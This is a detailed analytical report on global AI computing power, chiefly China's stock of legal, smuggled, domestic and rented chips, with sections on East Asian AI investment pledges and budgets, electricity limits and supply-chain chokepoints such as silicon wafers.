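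In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced an index that includes memory and links. It estimates how many requests a chip could serve at once if each came with a long stored context. On this index, the capacity of all AI chips sold grew 4.6 times in a year, while their 8-bit speed grew only 2.6 times, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. The index leaves out software. Nvidia's GB300 achieved about half the predicted output when Epoch tested it on Moonshot's Kimi K3, the Russian site iXBT reported in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). Huawei's chips probably fall further short of their predicted output than Nvidia's, because developers have had much less time to adapt their programs to them, but there is no good public measurement.

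### Adding Nvidia and Huawei chips together

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, by the analyst Aqib Zakaria, uses Epoch AI's figures for the chips that Chinese buyers have legally obtained. Converting them takes four steps:

1. Find the chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers. The conversion implies about 1,519 trillion operations per second for Huawei's Ascend 910C.
2. Multiply by 8 to get the TPP, which gives about 12,150.
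3. Divide by the H100's 15,832. One 910C is worth about 0.77 of an H100.
4. Multiply by the number of chips. For 650,000 chips, the result is about 499,000 H100e.

| Chip | Number | TPP | H100e per chip | Total H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 and A800 | 319,000 | 4,992 | 0.32 | 101,000 |
| Nvidia H800 | 116,000 | 15,832 | 1.00 | 116,000 |
| Nvidia H20 | 1,495,000 | 2,368 | 0.15 | 224,000 |
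| Huawei Ascend 910B | 600,000 | 5,300 | 0.34 | 202,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 650,000 | 12,150 | 0.77 | 499,000 |
| All | 3,180,000 | | | 1,142,000 |

Nvidia made 61% of these chips, but its chips have only 39% of the computing power measured in H100e. Measured by memory bandwidth, the H20s would equal about 1.8 million H100s, eight times their total in the table, and Nvidia would be far ahead again. H100e is therefore a better guide to how much training a stock of chips could support than to how many users it could serve.

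### China on all three counts

Zakaria then added smuggled chips, chips from smaller Chinese makers and chips rented abroad. The ranges are his 90% intervals.

| Source | H100e, central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
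| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

Leading chip designers had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025. Chips physically in China account for about 1.8 million of these, or 9%, and including rented chips raises the share to 14%. A second ChinaTalk estimate, based on the computing power that Chinese models would need, gave a similar total.

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a similar share by location, with 72% of the AI computing power supplied since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that cites the same data, reports that China received 18% of the chips by number and that the American share of new computing power rose to 78% in the first half of 2026.

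China's share is smaller when measured by ownership. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world total at the end of 2025, less than any one of the largest American cloud companies. Chinese companies should own most of the chips in China and some abroad, so the estimate is probably low because it counts only Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips. Zakaria's figures for legal purchases and Huawei chips together come to about 1.16 million H100e, or 6%, and adding smuggled chips and the smaller Chinese brands accounts for the remaining difference.

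The Chinese government publishes its totals in exaFLOPS (billion billion operations per second). A reader of ChinaTalk pointed to a speech on the website of China's National Data Administration that put AI computing power at 1,590 exaFLOPS at the end of 2025. Chinese statistics usually count operations on 16-bit numbers, and an H100 does about 990 trillion of these per second, so the total would be 1.6 million H100e. If the figure refers to 8-bit numbers, it would be only 0.8 million. The 16-bit figure is fairly close to Zakaria's estimate of 1.8 million for China. The industry ministry has separately reported 1,882 exaFLOPS. Particle News' *China claims 1882 exaflops of AI compute far above public tallies* notes that this total is not comparable with rankings of the world's fastest supercomputers, which use a more demanding test with longer numbers.

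Lists of individual sites are less complete. In May 2025 Epoch AI found that about 15% of the computing performance of known AI clusters was located in China, but Federal Reserve staff (2026) warn that the Chinese part of such data covers only verified systems and is a lower bound. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the paper behind Epoch AI's list, adds that a cluster's location does not show who uses it.

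The newest total is higher. In October 2026 the Institute for Progress estimated that China had access to 4.6 million H100e and would have 8.8 million in 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. American-designed chips would make up about 65% of the 2027 total. Zakaria made his estimate in the spring, so growth accounts for some of the difference, but the 4.6 million figure is also within his range, which reached 4.8 million.

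Even a correct total would not show how much the chips are used. ChinaTalk's *China's Weird Chip Surplus, Explained* describes reports of idle computing centres in China from early 2024, when American controls should have made chips scarce. Companies also lease chips from one another. Moonshot trains its models on about 20,000 Nvidia chips leased from Alibaba, according to Bloomberg sources quoted in Asianet Newsable's *BABA Stock At Near Two-Month Highs*. Alibaba denied that the chips were H200s but did not deny supplying them.

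### Japan, South Korea and Taiwan: installed and announced chips

Epoch AI's owner database puts all the buyers it does not track individually into a single "Other" group, so it gives no total for Japanese, South Korean or Taiwanese companies. The location data do limit how much computing power could be in those three places, because the United States and China have 82%, and Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Europe, the Gulf, Southeast Asia and everyone else share the remaining 18%.

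Japan does better on older measures. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026) gives it 2.2 million installed servers, fifth in the world behind the United States (33.4 million), China (21.2 million), Britain and Germany. But this count gives a server that hosts websites the same weight as one full of AI accelerators. Taiwan's best-known project is a computing centre that Foxconn announced with Nvidia and the government in May 2025. It would have 10,000 chips from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200. That is about 25,000 H100e, a little over a quarter of the capacity of the Malaysian cluster that ByteDance plans to use.

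On 31 October 2025 Nvidia said that South Korea would get more than 260,000 of its processors: up to 50,000 each for the government, Samsung, SK and Hyundai, and 60,000 for Naver. Counted as B200s, these equal about 650,000 H100e, or 3% of the world total at the end of 2025. In the following months, less than 7% of the pledge was easy to identify as real hardware. The government had already ordered about 13,000 chips through three cloud companies, and Naver announced a cluster of 4,000 B200s in January 2026. Nvidia's accounts do not show how much of the pledge has been delivered, and more chips have probably arrived since.

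The delay affects the pledge's value as well as its credibility. SK expects to finish only the first phase of its site in late 2027. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, the world would by then be adding roughly six times as much computing power per quarter as when Nvidia made the pledge.

Rankings that mix announced and installed chips can be badly wrong. Voronoi, a data-graphics site, put South Korea fourth in the world with 5.1 million H100e and just over 20,000 chips, which would make each chip 250 times as powerful as an H100. Its American total of 39.6 million H100e is about twice the total sold worldwide. The ranking apparently counts planned data centres. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* lists announced South Korean projects of 3 and 1 gigawatts. At the average power per H100e in The Decoder's *Global AI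 compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), 3 gigawatts would be enough for about 4.5 million H100e. The State of AI Report, an annual survey of the industry, avoids the problem in its *Compute Index* by listing deployed, installing and announced Nvidia chips separately.

Figures for China need the same care. The Institute for Progress's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated that the January 2026 rule could permit exports of up to one million chips, but a sale still needs a licence, a buyer and Beijing's consent. Developers in Xinjiang and Qinghai filed plans for 39 data centres with more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips, but the filings don't show that they had found a supplier.

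### Smuggled chips

Estimates of smuggling start from court cases, journalism and the Chinese black market, because the accounts record smuggled chips as sales to other places. Business Today reports that Jefferies, an American investment bank, estimated in a newsletter of 19 November 2026 that up to 240,000 Nvidia chips may have gone to China illegally since 2024. The article gives no method, and the figure is low compared with estimates that explain theirs. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a central estimate of 466,000 chips by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 211,000 to 1.09 million. In computing power, its central estimate is 660,000 H100e, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

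Grunewald and Fist (2025) made the first careful estimate in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a paper for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think-tank. They multiplied the likely number of black-market sellers by the likely sales of each and got about 140,000 chips for 2024. Because neither number is well known, they drew thousands of random values from a plausible range for each, and got results from about 20,000 to 800,000. Epoch AI used much the same method for one half of its estimate, assuming 38 to 150 sellers in 2024, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It then added chips for buyers who bypass the sellers, and arrived at about 700,000 H100e for 2024 and 2025 together.

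The other half of Epoch's estimate starts from named cases, which add up to about 282,000 H100e. Two cases account for nine-tenths of that total. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion of servers to a front company, and Bloomberg reported chips missing from the sites of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Epoch reduces the total because some claims may be false and some chips may never have reached China. It then divides the result by the share of smuggling it thinks investigators detect.

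That share affects the estimate more than anything else. If 150,000 H100e from the known cases arrived and investigators find a quarter of all smuggling, which is Epoch's central assumption, the true total is 600,000. If they find a tenth, it is 1.5 million, and if they find 80%, it is under 190,000. Epoch based its rate partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, and nobody knows whether chip smugglers are easier to catch than tax evaders.

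Zakaria's 452,000 H100e is close to Epoch's result, but the estimates are not independent. He took his 2024 figure from Grunewald and Fist, and Epoch's seller model also draws on their work. News can also change such estimates a lot. Zakaria's central figure for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e when the Supermicro case became public.

Customs records provide a separate check. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion gap would be enough to buy about 180,000 H100e. Ordinary errors or goods passing through from elsewhere may explain some of the gap, but they are unlikely to explain all of it.

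### Rented chips and the Megaspeed case

For most of 2026, Chinese companies could legally rent chips abroad that they could not import. Nvidia told Tom's Hardware in March that it vets every cloud partner and that the ByteDance plan was lawful if the operator built the site in line with export rules. Washington changed the legal position in November with the rule on remote access.

Cloud companies do not publish how much computing power they rent to Chinese customers. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimated a lower and an upper limit. For the upper limit, she started from the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 and subtracted sales to China, sales to companies that do not rent out chips, and the capacity that leading American AI developers use. This left about 9 million, which Chinese companies could rent only if there were no other customers.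 For the lower limit, she added up the deals that journalists had confirmed, which came to about 670,000. She thinks the true figure is probably near the lower limit. Zakaria's estimate is similar, at about 1 million. The Institute for Progress uses 1 million for 2026 and expects 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

Zakaria doubted that these chips were very useful for training, because of the delay in sending data between China and Southeast Asia. A reader objected that Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad matter more. The objection is persuasive, because the constant exchange of results during training happens inside the data centre, so a slow connection to Beijing does little harm.

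Megaspeed shows how hard it can be to separate renting from smuggling. The company, founded in 2023, became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. According to Business Today, which cites Jefferies, the Institute for Progress estimates that Megaspeed rents about 86,000 processors to Alibaba and other Chinese customers. In reporting quoted by Epoch AI, 86,000 is instead roughly how many processors' worth of equipment Nvidia found when it checked Megaspeed's sites. The company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025.

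Nvidia appears to have been able to locate 86,000 of the chips, but that figure does not show how many of them Chinese customers were renting. Epoch AI lists the other 50,000 as possibly smuggled, and its simulations allow for the possibility that none of them went to China. An analyst who counted all 136,000 chips as rented and then added the missing 50,000 to the smuggling total would count those 50,000 twice.

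In December 2026 Reuters described 110 contracts, orders and financing agreements from 2024 and 2025 involving Nvidia technology, worth $13.3 billion. A summary by the Romanian agency Mediafax, *Afaceri de 13,3 miliarde de dolari cu tehnologie Nvidia* (2026), mentions a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion for 615 computing systems linked to an Alibaba affiliate, Apex Enterprise Solutions. The documents do not prove that anyone shipped equipment to China illegally, or that Chinese firms used the chips remotely. On 23 November the US government put Megaspeed and Apex on a trade blacklist. Megaspeed has denied breaking the law, Alibaba disputes the accusations about its affiliate, and Nvidia says it complies with American sanctions and is cooperating with Congress.

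Bloomberg has also found restricted chips at a Shanghai data centre with ties to Megaspeed's founder. According to The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*, a Chinese company pledged a rack of 72 Blackwell chips there as security for a loan. Bloomberg traced the serial number to Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker, which declined to name the buyer and said it obeys the law. The rack's owner calls its dealings with Megaspeed ordinary commercial cooperation, and Bloomberg found no evidence that Megaspeed itself sent the hardware to China, according to IBTimes UK's *NVIDIA-Powered Servers Surface at Alice Huang-Linked China Site*. The rack, which has about 180 H100e of computing power, proves that restricted equipment reaches China but gives little indication of how much.

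### Electricity as a limit

A data centre that draws 1 gigawatt all year uses 8.8 terawatt-hours, which is less than 0.1% of China's electricity but about 0.9% of Japan's, 1.5% of South Korea's and 3% of Taiwan's. At the average of about 1.5 million H100e per gigawatt, South Korea's 260,000 promised processors would need a little over 400 megawatts, well under 1% of national supply. The difficulty for that project is getting the power to the right place at the right time.

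China has the most room for data centres, and it needs that room because its chips use more electricity. Europe 2031 calculates from Epoch AI's owner data that China has about 11% of the world's AI computing when measured by electricity use, about twice its share by speed. Its chips therefore use more than twice as much electricity per calculation as those elsewhere. Inner Mongolia offers cheap power and a cool climate, and Global Times' *China's first supernode for 2t-parameter models enters service in Ulanqab* reports that the city of Ulanqab had 172,000 petaFLOPS in operation by the end of 2025. That would be 11% of the national total, if both figures use the same method. Cheap electricity doesn't fully make up for weaker chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* concludes that American data centres are much more cost-efficient, although unrestricted Chinese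 access to Nvidia's H200 would narrow the difference.

The grid is the main obstacle to building data centres in Japan. Companies want to build near Tokyo and Osaka, where a large new connection can take years. The eastern and western halves of the country also run on different frequencies, which limits how much power they can share. South Korea's data centres are concentrated around Seoul, while much of its power comes from the coasts. Since 2024, new users that need 10 megawatts or more have had to pass a review of their effect on the grid. This gives developers a reason to consider the rural south-west, where wind and solar power are growing.

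Taiwan has the tightest electricity supply of the four. It imports almost all its fuel and closed its last nuclear reactor in May 2025. Chip factories use a large share of its electricity, with TSMC alone using nearly a tenth. In 2024 the state power company stopped accepting applications for data centres above 5 megawatts in the north of the island. When Foxconn announced its 100-megawatt centre with Nvidia, its chairman said the company would build it in stages, starting with 20 megawatts, because of the power it needs.

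## Measuring investment: pledges, budgets and money spent

Investment is harder to compare than chips because the term can mean spending hoped for over the next fifteen years, this year's budget allocations, loan guarantees, or money already spent. On 29 June 2026, South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, presented a plan for chips, data centres and robots. Published totals for the plan ranged from $576 billion to about $1 trillion, while the companies' own announcements added up to about $3 trillion.

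### Four kinds of money

An announced total is the amount governments and companies say they intend to spend, usually over many years, but they are not obliged to spend it. An approved budget is money that a parliament has allowed a government to spend, normally within a year. A state loan is meant to be repaid, and a guarantee costs the state nothing unless the borrower fails to repay. Actual spending appears later in public accounts and company reports.

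Rapidus, founded in 2022 to make 2-nanometre chips in Japan, gets several of these at once. According to Jiji Press's *Industry Ministry to Invest Additional 150 B. Yen in Rapidus* (2026), the government had put 250 billion yen into the company by August 2026 and had decided to give it about 2.4 trillion yen for research and development. Three large banks plan to lend it around 2 trillion yen, and the economy ministry will guarantee about 80% of that. Together these sums come to about 4.65 trillion yen, of which the state has committed 2.65 trillion, and it would owe up to 1.6 trillion more if Rapidus defaults. In fiscal 2026, which began in April, the state is putting in 150 billion yen of equity and, according to Argus Media, 631.5 billion yen of subsidies, about 780 billion in all.

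A very large announced total can also include only a small amount of public money. South Korea's National Growth Fund aims to raise more than 100 trillion won for high-tech industries. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Government allocates 10.1 trillion won for AI in budget* (2025) reports that the government would contribute 1 trillion won in 2026, the state-owned Korea Development Bank would raise 50 trillion, and pension funds and private investors would supply the rest. The government's money takes the first losses, so a 1% loss on a 100-trillion-won fund would wipe out the government's contribution. Critics note that similar funds under earlier presidents lost momentum when the government changed.

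Budgets also change before approval. In August 2025 the South Korean government proposed spending 10.1 trillion won on AI in 2026. That December the ruling and opposition parties moved 4.3 trillion won from AI programmes, policy funds and other items to other spending (The Korea Herald, *Assembly passes budget for 2026 before legal deadline*, 2025).

In Japan, ministries submit spending requests months before the government drafts a budget. The Star's *Ministry seeks unprecedented US$49bil budget* (2026) reports that the economy ministry has requested 7.8 trillion yen for fiscal 2027, including 2 trillion for AI, chips and robots. The 2 trillion is 61% more than the 1.24 trillion yen for AI and chips in the ministry's summary of its draft budget for fiscal 2026 (2025), but about a third more than the roughly 1.5 trillion yen that a Finance Ministry budget paper (2025) gives when the latest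 supplementary budget is included. The second comparison is fairer because the government wants to rely less on the supplementary budgets that it usually adds during the year.

### Factories, data centres, models and research

In South Korea, private and public money go to different things. Companies are to pay for memory factories and data centres. The government's budget bill for 2027 allocates 21.3 trillion won to AI and the June plan. Financial News' *Government to invest 12 trillion won in public AI* (2026) lists 4.7 trillion won for NVIDIA processors and training data for a national AI model, 3.1 trillion for AI in robots and other machines, and 2.6 trillion for a special chip account. Parliament passed the 2027 budget on 2 December 2026. According to The Korea Times' *Science ministry's budget set at $22.5 bil. next year* (2026), the science ministry's share includes 9.4 trillion won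 for AI. Much of this probably overlaps with the 21.3 trillion.

Japan concentrates its AI and chip funding on two companies, Rapidus and Noetra. Noetra is the consortium that is to build an AI model for robots. Chen (2026) writes in *Japan launches US$6.2 billion AI initiative* that the government will give Noetra up to 1 trillion yen over five years, including 387.3 billion in fiscal 2026, and that later payments depend on progress. If Noetra gets the full amount, it will receive an average of about 153 billion yen a year over the other four years, less than half of the first payment. Rapidus and Noetra together should receive about 1.17 trillion yen in fiscal 2026, nearly four-fifths of the state's AI and chip money, even with the supplementary budget included.

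Adding spending on factories to spending on data centres would count some of the same money twice. A company that builds a data centre pays NVIDIA for processors, NVIDIA pays TSMC and SK hynix, and those two use their income to build factories.

### The four economies in one table

| Economy | Amount | Kind of money | Main purpose | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | $576 billion | Announced total | Memory factories and packaging | No end date |
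| South Korea | 21.3 trillion won ($16 billion) | Budget bill | Models, robots, chips | 2027 |
| South Korea | Over $70 billion (Samsung) | Company plan | Factories and research | 2026 |
| Japan | 2.4 trillion yen ($15 billion) for Rapidus | Subsidy | Chip development | Several years |
| Japan | Up to 1 trillion yen ($6.2 billion) for Noetra | Conditional subsidy | AI model for robots | Five years from 2026 |
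| Japan | 1.24 trillion yen ($8 billion) | Draft budget | Chips and models | Fiscal 2026 |
| Taiwan | $3 billion | Government plan | Data centres and computing power | Three years from 2024 |
| Taiwan | $52–56 billion (TSMC) | Company plan | Chip factories | 2026 |
| China | 344 billion yuan ($48 billion) | Capital of a state fund | Chip industry | From 2024 |
| China | $295 billion | Draft plan | AI infrastructure | Not fixed |
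| China | 380 billion yuan ($53 billion) (Alibaba) | Company plan | Cloud and AI | Three years from 2025 |
| China | 160 billion yuan ($23 billion) (ByteDance) | Company plan | Data centres and chips | 2026 |

The TSMC and ByteDance figures date from late 2025 or early 2026, and both companies may have changed their plans since. The $295 billion is for a plan that China is still drafting, according to The Next Web's *South Korea bets $880bn to win the AI era* (2026).

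President Lai Ching-te wants to make Taiwan an "AI island" (quoted in Taiwan News) through the New Ten Major AI Infrastructure Projects, a better-known government programme than the one in the table. The figure most often attached to it, more than NT$15 trillion (about $500 billion) by 2040, is a target for economic output, so the table of spending leaves it out. The table's $3 billion figure comes from *From strategic upgrading to sovereign AI*, in which Buzna (2026) adds that political disputes and budget delays have slowed Taiwan's AI programmes.

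The table omits Japan's largest number for a similar reason. The government's *Japan Growth Strategy* (2026) foresees more than 370 trillion yen of public and private investment by fiscal 2040, but this total covers 62 products and technologies in 17 fields, including shipbuilding, food technology and flying cars. AI and chips together make up one of the 17 fields.

Tom's Hardware reported that the American companies Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026, 77% more than in 2025, mostly on data centres and the equipment in them. Alibaba and ByteDance together plan to spend roughly $40 billion a year, about a twentieth as much. This comparison somewhat understates the computing power Chinese companies can use, because when ByteDance rents processors in Malaysia, the cloud company that owns them records the capital spending and ByteDance records only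 rent.

### South Korea's $576 billion, year by year

Published totals for the June plan differ because they cover different parts of it. Reuters' figure, carried by Aletihad, is "over $576 billion". It consists almost entirely of 800 trillion won for four memory factories in the south-west and 81 trillion for packaging. As PYMNTS notes, it covers only semiconductors. Bloomberg's 1,350 trillion won ($880 billion) leaves out packaging and adds 550 trillion for data centres. The official total is 1,558 trillion won, according to Theresia (2026) in *Mega-project plan envisions Korea as 'super-gap' industrial power*, an article on the presidential office's website. Theresia writes that companies have "collectively invested" the 550 trillion, although the data centres will start up in stages from 2029.

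Dollar figures also change with the exchange rate. In June, $576 billion was worth about 889 trillion won. By early December the won had strengthened, and the same 889 trillion won was worth about $670 billion, although no more money had been pledged.

Converting the $576 billion into yearly spending requires several assumptions, including how long the plan will last. The government gave no end date for the whole plan. *Q&A로보는 ‘3대메가프로젝트’* (2026), a briefing by the accounting firm Samil PwC, assumes ten years or more. *South Korean tech giants will invest $518 billion in chip plants* (Kim, 2026) reports that the companies did not say when they would finish the factories, and that SK Group's chairman, Chey Tae-won, said the company's existing cluster took nine years to set up. Ten to fifteen years seems a fair range.

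| | Over 10 years | Over 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| Spending a year | 89 trillion won | 59 trillion won |
| Share of 2024 GDP | 3.5% | 2.3% |
| Share of GDP if half the output serves AI | 1.7% | 1.2% |

The half in the last row is a guess, because nobody has published a split. The factories will make DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, as well as the high-bandwidth memory stacked from it. DRAM also goes into laptops and phones.

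The public share depends on whether tax breaks count. The 2027 bill has 2.6 trillion won for the chip account, 1.5 trillion for the south-western cluster and about 1.6 trillion for power and water. Some of this money may be counted twice, but even if none is, the total is about 6% of one year's spending at the ten-year pace. Tax breaks contribute more. A 2025 law lets large companies deduct about 20% of qualifying chip investment from their tax bills. If all the spending qualified, this would cost the state up to 18 trillion won a year and bring the public share to about a quarter.

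Much of the money may not be new. Samil PwC says the companies' totals of 4,755 trillion won include some earlier plans, and the government had already announced a $450 billion chip blueprint in 2021 and a $400 billion package in 2023. TechSpot reports that Samsung alone plans to spend over $70 billion on production and research in 2026, while the June plan comes to less than $58 billion a year for Samsung, SK hynix and their suppliers together. Both chipmakers could therefore carry out the plan without raising their yearly spending, by shifting it to the south-west as their sites near Seoul fill up.

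The Next Web says the $880 billion version "equals roughly 5%" of South Korea's 2024 output, and TechSpot repeats the figure. But the total is about half of a year's GDP, and 5% is right only for one year of the ten-year plan. At that pace, South Korea's spending would be more than twice as large a share of its economy as the four American companies' $725 billion is of the US economy.

### Factories abroad and state funds in China

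TSMC has promised to invest $165 billion in Arizona. The table's figures for its yearly capital spending include what it spends there, so they overstate its investment in Taiwan. As with computing power, the right count depends on the purpose. The Arizona plants should count as American in an estimate of how many chips the world could still buy if ships couldn't reach Taiwan, and as Taiwanese in a study of who earns the profits and owns the manufacturing knowledge. Counting them for both countries is always a mistake, and it is easy to make when one total comes from the US government and the other from company accounts. The same applies to Samsung's factory in Texas.

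Japan's pledge to invest $550 billion (about 80 trillion yen) in the United States, part of a tariff agreement between the two governments, shows how little cash such a pledge may need. The economy ministry's draft budget for fiscal 2026 backs it with 1.78 trillion yen of special bonds for the state export insurer, about 2% of the pledge's value. The insurer can cash the bonds only if it faces very large claims and cannot raise the money from private banks in time. Almost none of the pledge is therefore Japanese public spending in 2026, and none of it is investment in Japan.

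Statistics on private investment have the opposite fault in China's case, because they leave money out. Stanford HAI's 2026 index puts private investment in AI companies in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to 1. According to the index, this probably understates Chinese spending, since central and local governments also invest through "guidance funds", which take stakes in companies alongside private investors. The data also leave out AI spending that companies fund from their own profits. DeepSeek grew using money from its founder's hedge fund, so for years it barely appeared in such figures.

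These gaps are large, but not large enough to put China ahead of the United States. For China to draw level in 2025, its state-guided funds would have had to invest more than $270 billion in AI that year. That is over five times the capital of its third national chip fund, which will take years to invest it. The size of the American lead depends on how much state money one counts as going to AI.

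### The export boom of 2026

East Asian exporters are already earning money from American spending on data centres. South Korea exported $110.4 billion of semiconductors in the first four months of 2026, compared with a record $173.4 billion in all of 2025, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Semiconductor*. In August, Taiwan was on course for its first year of double-digit growth since 2010 because of its exports of AI hardware, according to *The AI boom is lifting economies across Asia* (Ang, 2026).

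South Korea's exports in October were $115.3 billion, 93.7% higher than a year earlier. Some of the increase came from extra working days. Average daily exports, which adjust for this, rose 76.1%, according to the Ministry of Finance and Economy's *Current Economic Situation, November 2026* (2026). Higher prices probably explain much of the rest. The ministry found that industrial output in September was only 1.2% higher than a year before and that retail sales were slightly lower. The International Monetary Fund expects the economy to grow 3.3% in 2026, according to Al Bayan's *كوريا الجنوبية تقر أكبر ميزانية في تاريخها بـ 610 مليارات دولار* (2026). That is the fastest rate since 2021, but far slower than the growth in exports. Memory has been so scarce that Apple and Microsoft raised the prices of some devices in June. Income from high prices can disappear quickly when supply catches up,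 even if factories keep running at full capacity.

Economists disagree about which countries should worry most. Danny Quah of the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy in Singapore told Fortune that Southeast Asia is enjoying a "sugar rush", because it supplies simpler chips, power and land, which other places can also supply. His argument applies less to Taiwan and South Korea, whose products few others can make. But Taiwan and South Korea depend on the same few customers, so a cut in American data-centre budgets would hurt both at once. Analysts have also warned of a glut of memory chips if demand cools, and factories approved during this shortage may not open until the mid-2030s.

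In South Korea the boom now also supports the state budget. The 2027 budget creates a Future Fund that will draw on extra tax revenue from chipmakers. The government proposed 162.3 trillion won for it, about a fifth of all its spending. Kim Woo-cheol, a tax professor at the University of Seoul, thinks the economy is already overheating and that spending on this scale is completely unsuitable, according to the Greek site Newsbeast (2026), which cites the Financial Times. The main opposition party wanted to use the money to repay government debt instead. The Korea Times' *National Assembly passes record $621.4 bil. budget for 2027* (2026) describes the compromise, under which parliament keeps more control over the fund and the government may use any surplus to redeem bonds. Recent experience supports the opposition's caution. In 2023, when memory prices slumped, Samsung's chip division lost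 nearly 15 trillion won, and the government collected about 56 trillion won less tax than it planned.

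## Chokepoints in the supply chain: who supplies what, and who could stop it

South Korean memory makers can charge very high prices in 2026 because memory is in short supply and their customers cannot buy it elsewhere. The South Korean government would need more than its companies' large market share to use this shortage to influence other countries. A step in production is a chokepoint if few suppliers perform it, buyers cannot replace those suppliers in time, and a government can cut off the supply.

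Sales figures are enough for the first test. The second depends on how long buyers' stocks would last and how long another supplier would need to replace the lost supply. The third depends on whether a government has the legal power to refuse a licence and whether the same company could fill the order from a factory abroad, in which case a refusal would do little.

An input's price is a poor guide to whether it is a chokepoint. An advanced wafer worth about $15,000 takes about $10 of helium, according to Kinaxis, which sells supply-chain software, yet a chip factory can't run without the gas. In AEI's *No Gas, No Chips* (2026), Chris Miller and Carl Jackson estimate that sales of specialty gases and chemicals for chips total roughly $5 billion a year, about half a percent of the $1 trillion chip industry that depends on them.

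Other writers use "chokepoint" more loosely. Globaïa, which publishes an online atlas of the AI supply chain, applies only the first test, marking 32 of its 109 stages as chokepoints because one company, country or site dominates them. *Technological Chokepoints* (Sim, Smith and Kakkad, 2026) includes anything that others can disrupt or exploit, so an earthquake zone would qualify. RAND's *Supply Chain Vulnerabilities May Worsen Critical Electrical Equipment Bottlenecks* combines supplier concentration with the number of importers, swings in trade and signs of falling imports. That is a better measure of vulnerability, but it doesn't show whether any government could cause a shortage on purpose.

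### A concentration index for silicon wafers

Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the suppliers' market shares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

A single monopolist scores 100² = 10,000, and a hundred equal suppliers score 100. American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated above 1,800.

Shin-Etsu had 29.4% of the silicon wafer market and SUMCO had 21.9%, according to figures from the early 2020s. If GlobalWafers, Siltronic and SK Siltron split the remaining 48.7% equally, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (the sum of the squared market shares) is about 2,140. The equal split is an assumption, but the index must be between about 1,340 and 2,330 as long as no other supplier is larger than SUMCO.

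An export control, however, applies to all of a country's companies together. Counting the two Japanese firms as one supplier with a 51.3% share raises the concentration index to about 3,420. Japanese licences mainly cover exports from Japan, but both firms also make wafers in the United States and Taiwan, so counting by plant location would lower the index again. Only the counts by country and by plant location are much use for judging a government's options.

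These figures don't measure how long it would take to replace a supplier. Chipmakers already certify wafers from several makers, so they could cope with losing one, though with difficulty. Losing the main supplier of the insulating film inside chip packages would be harder. Ajinomoto makes over 95% of it, so the index is above 9,000 however the rest is divided, and few buyers have a second supplier ready.

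### The Cambridge study and its two ways of counting

In November 2026, a University of Cambridge team published an inventory of the AI supply chain that is much longer than the usual short list of TSMC, NVIDIA and ASML. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the chain into 14 layers and 137 elements, such as helium, chip design and data-centre capacity. According to Infobae's *Un estudio revela que un tercio de la cadena de suministro global* (2026), the team also split the elements into 351 narrower specifications, which determine who can supply them, and matched them to almost 800 companies in 56 countries and territories.

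The team then read 117 AI policy documents from 43 countries and territories, the European Union and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. They recorded which elements each document named and how the government addressed them, such as by funding an activity, restricting it or only expressing a hope. About a third of all the references concerned four elements: public subsidies, standards, rules on where data is held, and national datasets. About a third of the 137 elements, mostly in the physical middle of the chain, did not appear in any document.

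The study usefully counts each country's positions in two ways. A headquarters-linked position is an element supplied by a company based in the country, wherever its factories are. A territorial position is an element produced in the country, whoever owns the plant. Switzerland has nine headquarters-linked positions and one territorial position. Vietnam has one headquarters-linked position and four territorial positions, including chip assembly and testing.

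Many chipmakers in East Asia have their head office in one country and factories in another. SK hynix, a South Korean company, makes ordinary memory chips in Wuxi, in mainland China, so Seoul can press its managers and Beijing can block shipments from the factory. Nexperia, a chipmaker with a Dutch head office and a Chinese owner, shows how much control over shipments can matter. After the Dutch government took control of the company in autumn 2025, China blocked exports from its Chinese plant, and carmakers ran short of simple chips. RUSI, a British defence think-tank, uses the episode as a warning about relying on too few suppliers.

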